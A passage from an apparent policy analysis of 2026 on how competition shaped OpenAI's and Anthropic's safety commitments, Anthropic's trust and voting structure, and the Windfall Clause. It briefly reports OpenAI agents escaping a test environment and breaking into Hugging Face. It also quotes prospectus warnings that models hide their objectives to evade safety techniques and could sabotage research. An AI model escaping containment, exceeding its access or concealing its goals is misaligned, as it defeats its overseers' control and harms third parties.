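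This resembles his argument for removing the cap, which was that there would be many great AGI companies and not one. The argument makes some sense here too, because a promise to assist the leader could concentrate power in the leader. But OpenAI had few serious competitors when it made the promise. By 2026 it had several, at least one of which, Anthropic, calls itself safety-focused, so the promise had become much more likely to require OpenAI to give something up.

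A newer OpenAI policy also depends on what rivals do, but unlike the Charter, which required more caution, it allows less. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing and securing dangerous models, lets the company adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

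OpenAI reasons that a rival's release raises the risk for everybody, so its own safeguards then prevent less harm. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, restricting a second model protects fewer people. But several labs can reason this way. Armstrong and colleagues describe a race in which each team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others, until they settle at a level that may be very dangerous. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rival, which limits how far it would lower its safeguards at each step, but it would still be lowering them in response to the rival.

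### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each listing the precautions a model would need once it reached certain dangerous abilities. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. This version made no exception for cases where a competitor kept training.

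Anthropic loosened parts of the policy several times before it changed that promise, and it gives mostly technical reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. It also began doing full assessments every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent testing over thoroughness. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching it. In May 2025 it dropped the requirement that its current security standard prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from users who got past a model's safeguards. The timing is a little uncomfortable, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard, about a week later.

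On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite without the unconditional promise. The company's promises about delay depend on its competitors. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter on its own.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
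| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

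The bottom row describes the race that is most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model and probably most likely in practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept overtaking one another in 2026, so the top row would rarely have applied. The first two rows also cover only highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace its entire research staff at a comparable cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

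Anthropic explains its decision as a response to the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

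The argument is strong against pausing alone for years. It is weaker against pausing for a few weeks to fix a specific fault, since a lab that did so might lose some customers but would be unlikely to lose its place at the frontier. The 2023 promise was also valuable because keeping it might hurt the lab. A promise to be careful when everybody else is careful, or when nobody else is close, binds a lab mainly when being careful would put it at little disadvantage.

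In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from labs worthless. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure, an explanation he thinks is oversimplified but not wrong.

The rewrite did add a requirement that Anthropic publish regular Risk Reports on its models and submit some of them to outside reviewers, who may publicly disagree with the company. At least 200 employees see the full text. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates the danger anyway, the board and the trust that elects most of its members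 must also approve the report. The extra approval makes this argument, the most convenient excuse, harder to use. OpenAI's conditions for adjusting its safeguards include no comparable vote.

### Slowing down only together

By the summer of 2026, the labs were asking for someone to slow them all down at once. In June, Anthropic wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and outsiders could verify it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company published this three days after confidentially filing to sell its shares. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter about the pace of frontier AI development, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter called for ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to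 the same rules at the same time, Fortune (2026) reports.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, and that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

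Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but considers everything else useless unless the whole industry takes part. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes passages in which the company tells investors that it advocates industry-wide standards so that capabilities don't outpace safety, and that such standards could affect when it releases models or "otherwise slow our growth".

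In the example with two labs, a joint slowdown that both keep to raises each lab's expected result from $85 billion to $95 billion. Even a purely selfish company could support such a slowdown, so Anthropic's support is poor evidence that it would give up money for safety. It is better evidence that the labs see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow, and that the industry shouldn't police itself. A slowdown could protect whoever is ahead. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were trying to catch up, also responded favourably to the plan. They had little reason to do so if they thought it would only preserve Anthropic's lead, though they may not have expected it to be carried out.

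Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, controls on the pace of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The speed limits are the most striking proposal because Anthropic had told investors a month earlier that it would lose to its rivals unless AI helped to improve itself. Such limits would threaten Anthropic's business plan if they applied only to Anthropic.

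A shared limit also has to be enforceable. Anthropic admitted in a June post that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. American labs and officials fear that China would take the lead if they alone slowed down, and China's open-weight models are just a few months behind.

### Customers, courts and the cost of getting caught

The example with two labs assumes that customers don't care whether a lab skipped its tests. In the model from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), by contrast, the public may find out that a team ignored safety, and the team then earns nothing because nobody adopts its product.

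Skipping safety tests is much less attractive if a lab that is caught might lose the prize itself. With a prize of $200 billion and a rival that runs its tests, skipping is no longer worthwhile if the chance of exposure is above about 8 percent. Even for an unlimited prize, that threshold rises only to 17 percent. A fixed loss of $500 billion deters less as the prize grows, but a lab that might lose the prize has more at stake when the prize is larger.

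Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was competing with Google's sister company Waymo. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and regulators said the company had not at first shown them the full video. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them. An AI lab might avoid a similar outcome after an accident if its customers depended on its models or couldn't trace the accident to a skipped test.

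Courts can also make a lab pay for harm to others, so it has to count some of the costs it would otherwise ignore. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a disaster wiped out Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, skipping tests would still be profitable for any prize above $350 billion. Insurance wouldn't cover the difference. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the insurance industry "in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Liability is therefore likely to work best against serious accidents that the company could survive.

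Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both claims are his own account of his company. Better evidence is that safety policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, and those laws also apply to competitors.

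OpenAI has also slowed itself down at least once. It paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". No rule about rivals prevented the pause. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the pause can't have been very long or broad.

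Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a lab keeping a limit on the use of its models even though doing so hurt its business. The American military wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that the conflict could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers may delay purchases, buy nothing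 or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic could have avoided all of this by giving way, so a lab doesn't always choose the money. But the dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, while the race model is about how quickly a lab builds the next one. A lab could consistently refuse to build weapons and still rush its safety tests. Turning away a customer reduces revenue but doesn't necessarily slow development. It may even have helped Anthropic recruit, and the company's sales still grew very quickly.

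### Whether competition caused the changes

All three commitments depend on rivals. OpenAI would have had to stop competing under the Charter if a careful rival came near AGI, while the 2025 provision lets it relax its safeguards if a rival is careless. Anthropic's 2023 promise didn't mention competitors, but its current promises to delay no longer apply if a competitor is close behind and careless.

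Competition almost certainly helped cause Anthropic's change of 2026. The company said so, and although a company that drops a promise has a motive to blame its rivals, the new rules do make its duty to delay depend on what OpenAI or Google is doing. Anthropic also had a technical reason, since it found that it couldn't specify years in advance which tests and controls a future model would need. That would explain why it replaced fixed lists of controls with a general duty to argue that a model is safe, but not why the duty to delay depends on its rivals.

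The other changes are less clearly linked to competition. Anthropic made its earlier changes while competition was growing, but the reasons it gave would be plausible even without rivals. A lab with no rivals might also have decided that testing every three months was too often. OpenAI wrote its 2025 provision explicitly for a world with careless rivals, though reserving the right to lower its safeguards is different from lowering them. The Charter's promise disappeared as OpenAI's rivals grew stronger, but Altman's remarks about sharing power don't establish whether that was the reason.

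Separating the effect of rivals from the effect of the prize is even harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to hurry into impatience for the reward, harm that falls on other people, and competition between labs. The first two would remain even if a lab had no competitors. A monopolist that expected to earn $1.2 trillion a year would give up close to $300 billion by starting 90 days later. No lab has said that it weakened a safety promise because the expected returns were so large, and a lab that did so would be unlikely to say it.

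Sharma suggests that before approving any launch, a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay. For Anthropic, the fixed computing bill over that time would be about $17 billion, based on commitments due in the year to September 2027. It could afford to wait, because it had far more cash than that even before its shares went on sale, and its existing models would keep bringing in money. Export controls forced it to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026, yet its revenue still grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter. But it may not be able to afford losing customers to a rival with a better model.

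## Anthropic's trust, founders' votes and public shareholders

Anthropic has never capped its investors' returns, so its stockholders would have a claim on all of any windfall it earned. The company limits their power instead. People who bought shares in November 2026 got an uncapped claim on future profit but almost no say in how Anthropic develops AI. Most of the formal power lies with the company's seven founders and a trust whose members own no shares.

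### What the directors have to balance

Directors of an ordinary American company may have little choice but to accept when somebody offers their stockholders a great deal of money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to stockholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum.

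Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which gives its directors more freedom. According to its October 2026 prospectus, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law doesn't specify how much weight each gets. Delaware courts accept the balance chosen by informed directors with no personal stake in the decision, unless no sensible person would approve of it. A board could therefore legally hold back a profitable model for six months, or release it and say it had weighed the danger.

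OpenAI's directors have less discretion on paper, because on safety and security questions they may consider only the mission.

Anthropic also has a lot of freedom in how it measures its benefit to humanity. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company assesses itself against five goals, which range from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and the trust adds a closing commentary. All this has little precedent, because the other public benefit corporations on the stock market, such as the glasses maker Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are tiny by comparison.

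### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no right to profit.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
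| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the founders' 50.1 percent and the trust's board majority belong to two separate votes, so adding them makes no sense. But between them, the founders and the trust can elect every director. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon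 Musk*).

Anthropic publicly described the trust in 2023 in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, saying it wanted directors to have good reason to balance profit against the public benefit when it expected a decision's consequences "to reach far beyond Anthropic". The trustees hold no equity and receive no share of the profits. Cory Weinberg of The Information reports that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

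The trust's majority on the board may be weaker than it looks. Sharma notes that under the company's charter, filling one of the trust's seats requires additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

The founders vote their single Class F share as a group. If most of them can't agree, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, so a serious quarrel between the founders is one of the few situations in which public shareholders could decide an outcome. New share issues can't dilute the 50.1 percent, and a founder can give away 98 percent of her shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls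 powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. An outsider who bought most of the voting stock would therefore need several years to replace even the directors whom stockholders elect.

### A delay that the founders oppose

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that it expects to be very profitable. The four directors chosen by the trust want three more months of tests, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the other founders want to release it now.

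Amodei and the officer in charge of the scaling policy would normally make the first decision about a dangerous model. It isn't obvious that the board would get a vote. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas legal scholar quoted in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), had not seen any "explicit mandate" in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on such a model.

The trust's directors could still force a delay. In October, the board's safety and risk committee had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both appointed by the trust. They could bring the release to the full board, which could order the delay by four votes to three. If Amodei refused to obey, the same four directors could dismiss him, because Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's management.

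All four directors would have to vote together. If one sided with the founders, the trustees could replace that director, but they couldn't order the delay themselves, because the prospectus gives them no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They have a direct veto only over a release that Anthropic defends mainly by pointing to the danger from other companies' AI. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can stop company decisions, which is accurate for such a release but overstates the trust's power over most other decisions.

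The trust's directors could also lose their majority if one of their seats were empty. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four seats, resigned in May 2026, and the trust hadn't replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, while Anthropic prepared to sell its shares, the trust's directors could not have outvoted Amodei. If the listed company has kept the tie-break rule, a single vacancy among the trust's seats could again let him decide tied votes.

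The founders have few formal ways to fight a board determined to wait. Their 50.1 percent lets them replace three directors the trust didn't choose. They can't order a release through a stockholder vote, because Delaware law leaves such decisions to the board. They also can't amend the charter alone, because the board has to propose any amendment first.

The founders' informal power is much greater than their formal power, because they run the company and could threaten to leave and take employees with them. Anthropic's trust could win a board vote and then lose to a staff revolt, as OpenAI's directors did after they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

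If the founders support the delay and only outside shareholders object, the outsiders can't elect any directors. They can sell their shares or sue, but a court would probably accept the delay as a reasonable balance. Anthropic's structure therefore protects strongly against impatient investors, but much less against founders who are in a hurry.

### How someone could overrule or change the trust

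Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The prospectus's opening summary of share rights supports only part of this reading. It gives the founders a majority on general matters and the employees a vote on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. It doesn't mention either group voting on whether to release a model or remove the trust's directors. Mowshowitz may well be right that the founders and employees can together change the trust or its powers, but that would be a slow way to reverse a three-month delay.

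Anthropic designed the trust with roughly this kind of override from the start. Its 2023 description included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company justified them on the grounds that the trust was an experiment. Trustees who choose their own successors don't answer to any voters, so somebody had to be able to stop them if they behaved badly. The employees' Class E votes may be a newer version of this safeguard, since they would prevent the founders from using the override alone.

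It is hard to guess how employees would vote if they had that power. A long delay could cost many of them a lot of money, but some joined the company because they worry about AI.

The charter is harder to use against the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which analysed an earlier version of it, concluded that the Class T stock would last forever unless the trust chose to convert it into ordinary stock. Loops found much the same in the charter of September 2026 and inferred that any way to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic did not publish until three weeks later, with the prospectus.

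The agreement also limits who can go to court if someone breaks its terms. Outside investors must have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep that much throughout the case. Buyers in the November offering together took only about 5 percent of the company, so they would probably fall short even if they all sued together. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock, which presumably doesn't count towards the 10 percent. The trustees, the company and the founders' group have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

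This leaves a gap if the trustees fail to do their job. Apart from very large investors, only the trustees themselves and the people they are supposed to check could take them to court. By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit, despite its weaknesses, answers to two attorneys general.

### What the trust has done with its powers

The trust has used its power to elect directors several times. By October 2026, the board members it had chosen were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. There is no public record of the trust removing a director, rejecting a risk report or forcing the company to delay a model.

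That record is hard to interpret. The trustees advise the board and could replace most of it, so they may get their way without a public fight. Or they may never have seriously disagreed with management. The long vacancy is weak evidence that the trust has not been watchful, because filling the seat is the simplest use of its main power, and the trust lost its majority by leaving the seat empty.

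Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its membership in late October gives his view some support. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. All four have experience with serious institutions, but none is best known for AI safety research. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was one of the trust's first members, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

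But someone can recognise a dangerous product without being able to build one. Anthropic points out that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Companies in his industry routinely wait years for safety trials before earning anything from a product, so he may find it easier than most software executives would to tell a chief executive to wait.

### What buyers learned about the risks

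The prospectus says that the directors must balance the mission against profit, without promising that the mission will always come first. It also says that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted by KSL). Buyers therefore know that the company might give up some of their money for the public benefit, but not how much.

Anthropic is more specific about what could go wrong. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to Nolan. The filing warns that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that people inside the company share. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research. The filing warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce faults into the training of its successors. It also says that models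 have become better at getting around some safety techniques by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

Nolan thinks these may be the wildest risk disclosures ever made by a company going public, but Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment as a fairly ordinary engineering problem, and plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Their views differ because the filing is extraordinary compared with other prospectuses, but quite restrained for a company whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

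A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that a company will act on it. Lawyers list every serious danger because investors can sue over known risks that the company didn't disclose. But the warnings could still help a cautious board, because an investor who bought shares after reading that AI might cause a catastrophe would have trouble claiming to be surprised by a delay for safety tests.

Founder control doesn't seem to have harmed investors in other technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The comparison makes founder control look better than it is, because the most promising companies are also the ones that can persuade investors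 to accept weak voting rights.

### What a delay would cost each group

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $23 billion at the end of the first day of trading. Together they own around 9 percent of the company. If Anthropic earned $1.2 trillion a year, their stake would entitle them to about $110 billion of it, before any dilution, while the trustees would get only their pay.

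Suppose the three-month delay knocked 5 percent off the share price.

| | Loss |
|---|---|
| All shareholders together | $88 billion |
| Each founder | $1.2 billion |
| Each trustee | Nothing |

The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes, which would reduce each one's personal loss to a little over $230 million. The rest of the loss would fall on the causes they want to support, so the pledge doesn't entirely remove the temptation. A founder who expects her money to save lives may be even more reluctant to see the price drop.

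Shareholders can give away shares and still control their votes. Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

The trustees' lack of a financial interest is the best argument for the arrangement. Unlike anyone else near the top of the company, they can consider a delay without losing a billion dollars. However, Anthropic chose the first trustees itself. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in that choice might help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and he called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A trustee with no financial interest can still admire the founders, or trust their judgement on technical questions more than her own.

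The trust was meant to be a check on management, but its control of most board seats has also given the founders influence over the search for new directors. Because of that control, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee.

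The conflict between money and caution predates the listing, because founders and staff already owned valuable shares. Private investors repriced Anthropic only every few months, but the price now changes every trading day, and employees can see within minutes what a delay has cost them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

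Sharma proposes rules that would make a delay easier to defend. A company should write down who can pause a release, what evidence triggers a pause, what has to change before work resumes, and who can override the pause. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't release the model and explain afterward. The trust's directors would then no longer have to win an argument about whether to involve the board while customers were already waiting for the model.

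Even then, investors can put pressure on the company through contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google's Class N shares give it no vote on when Anthropic releases a model, but a delay could put some of that money at risk if it made Anthropic miss a target.

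## The Windfall Clause and other plans to share very large AI profits

Anthropic's trust can influence how the company earns its money, but any windfall would still belong to the shareholders. The most detailed plan for sharing some of it more widely is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a simple version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Shareholders would keep everything up to perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and humanity would share the rest. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea in a report with a schedule of payments, an analysis of American law and replies to the objections they expected.

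Companies would have to sign before anyone knows which of them will earn a windfall. A lab with a one-in-a-hundred chance of that gives up little by signing, but it would give up a fortune if it signed after earning one.

### What a signatory would pay

The sample schedule works like income tax brackets. The brackets are based on pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, so the dollar thresholds rise as the world economy grows. The dollar amounts below assume a gross world product of $120 trillion.

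| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of this band given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A firm that earned 2 percent of world output would make $2.4 trillion and owe

payment = (1% × $1.08 trillion) + (20% × $1.2 trillion) ≈ $251 billion

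or about 10 percent of its profit.

The 1 percent band lets the company and the charity practise while the sums are small. The early payments could also help enforce the clause in court, since a company that had paid for years would struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound. In 2018, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach this band. Nvidia has now reached it too, and at its latest quarterly pace it would owe at least $1.4 billion a year.

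Under these mild terms, a firm whose profit equaled exactly 1 percent of world output would give away $10.8 billion and keep more than 99 percent of its profit. If that firm were OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation's current stake would entitle it to about $270 billion of the same profit, and under the old profit cap the nonprofit would eventually have received nearly all of it. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the schedule only as an illustration and write that they are "not very confident" the clause should be adopted.

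### Why the promise is cheap, and whether it would bind

In the report's example, a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year forever. Taking 10 percent off for each year of waiting, those payments are worth $65 billion today, so the 1 percent chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million. (The more usual method of dividing by 1.1 for each year gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion.) For comparison, the drug company Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million in cash that year.

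The promise would cost a leading lab far more today. If Anthropic has a one-in-ten chance of earning 2 percent of world output every year, starting in a decade, signing would cost its shareholders about $97 billion now, or 5.5 percent of the company's first-day market value. The report anticipated this problem and called the project time-sensitive.

The legal argument also rests mainly on the low cost at signing. Directors of a Delaware company may give to charity if the gift is reasonable, and courts treat the tax code's limit on deductions, 10 percent of taxable income, as a helpful guide. A payment of $251 billion would slightly exceed that limit. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company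 at $100 million. The original grant wasn't excessive just because he later made more than $5.3 billion from it. OpenAI and Anthropic should find the promise easier to justify than most companies would, because directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the public anyway.

The charity would be the other party to the contract. If it promised something in return, such as setting up programmes to distribute the money, the clause would be an ordinary contract. American courts also often enforce a promise to donate when the charity promises nothing in return, especially if somebody has relied on it. A shareholder who sued to stop the payments would be asking a judge to take away the charity's contractual rights, and courts rarely do that to an innocent third party. These arguments seem plausible, but according to the report, judges might depart from precedent because the contract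 is so novel.

A company might sign the Windfall Clause to attract staff and customers, or to make the government less likely to seize its profits. During the Second World War, the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made so much money from Congolese uranium that its profits became a political embarrassment. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

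### Would investors fund a company that signs?

If two labs have the same prospects and only one has to give away a fifth of its largest profits, investors will pay less for that lab's shares. The more public-spirited lab could then lose the race because it can't afford as many chips. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and suggest paying the charity in shares and selling new investors preferred shares with a better claim on the windfall.

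A former equity analyst who discussed the report with O'Keefe online doubted that this would help. A company that owes $1 billion in shares can spend $1 billion buying shares back, and a company that owes cash can raise it by selling shares, so the form of payment hardly matters. A senior claim protects an investor mainly in bankruptcy, when the company would owe nothing under the clause.

The company could exempt new shares from the clause. This would reassure investors, but it would also let the company dilute its obligation. If 80 old shares carry an obligation of 50 percent and the company sells 10 exempt ones, the effective rate falls to about 44 percent. A start-up issues shares to investors and staff for years, so it could shrink the obligation to almost nothing before it made any profit.

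O'Keefe replied that later advice favoured creating a special class of shares at the time of signing. A trust would hold these shares, which would be almost worthless at first and last in line for payment. New investors would then know what they were buying. The existing owners would still bear the cost, because they would get a lower price when they sold shares to those investors.

OpenAI has since tried something similar with its foundation's warrant, and investors have still bought shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation. They evidently tolerate a claim on the gains from extreme success if it is small or remote enough.

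The analyst also worried that the clause would discourage investment by a company that had already reached the higher bands. A project that returns 20 percent before tax would return 15 percent after a 25 percent tax, and 11 percent if the company also had to donate 20 percent of its pre-tax profit and couldn't deduct the donation. A company that needs a 12 percent return would drop the project. O'Keefe conceded that the clause would discourage some innovation but thought its benefits were probably larger.

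### Hidden profits, powerful firms and taxes

A signatory could try to move its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed. The clause can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits. Selling the AI to an outsider wouldn't avoid the obligation either, because the sale price would count as profit. If the AI is worth $3 trillion, the company gains nothing by selling it for less, and if it sells at full price, the charity still gets its share.

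It is harder to stop a company from spending the money before it becomes profit. A lab that put every spare dollar into its next data centre could report no profit for years while its shares became immensely valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues mention basing the payments on market value instead, since a company can't easily depress its share price without angering its owners. But the company might then owe billions in a year when it made a loss.

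A company rich enough to owe hundreds of billions of dollars may also be strong enough to ignore the contract, by winning every lawsuit or by bribing and threatening officials. The report suggests choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the charity's legal fees, and giving the charity access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would help against a company with better lawyers, but not much against one more powerful than the state, and a tax would fail in that case too.

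Many people would prefer a tax, because elected governments would then decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues largely agree and say the clause shouldn't replace taxation, but they reply mainly that a few companies are easier to persuade than a political majority. They add that the contract could release a company from its obligation if its taxes and donations together passed a reasonable limit. A national tax would also mostly benefit the country that collects it, while a charity could spend the money anywhere.

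### Adding the clause to a race

The clause was meant to spread wealth, but it could also make the race to build transformative AI safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack add the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, cautious teams develop AI more slowly, and "enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. Bova, Müller and Harack assume that one firm wins, that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Under the last assumption, a firm cannot attract all the investment by refusing to sign.

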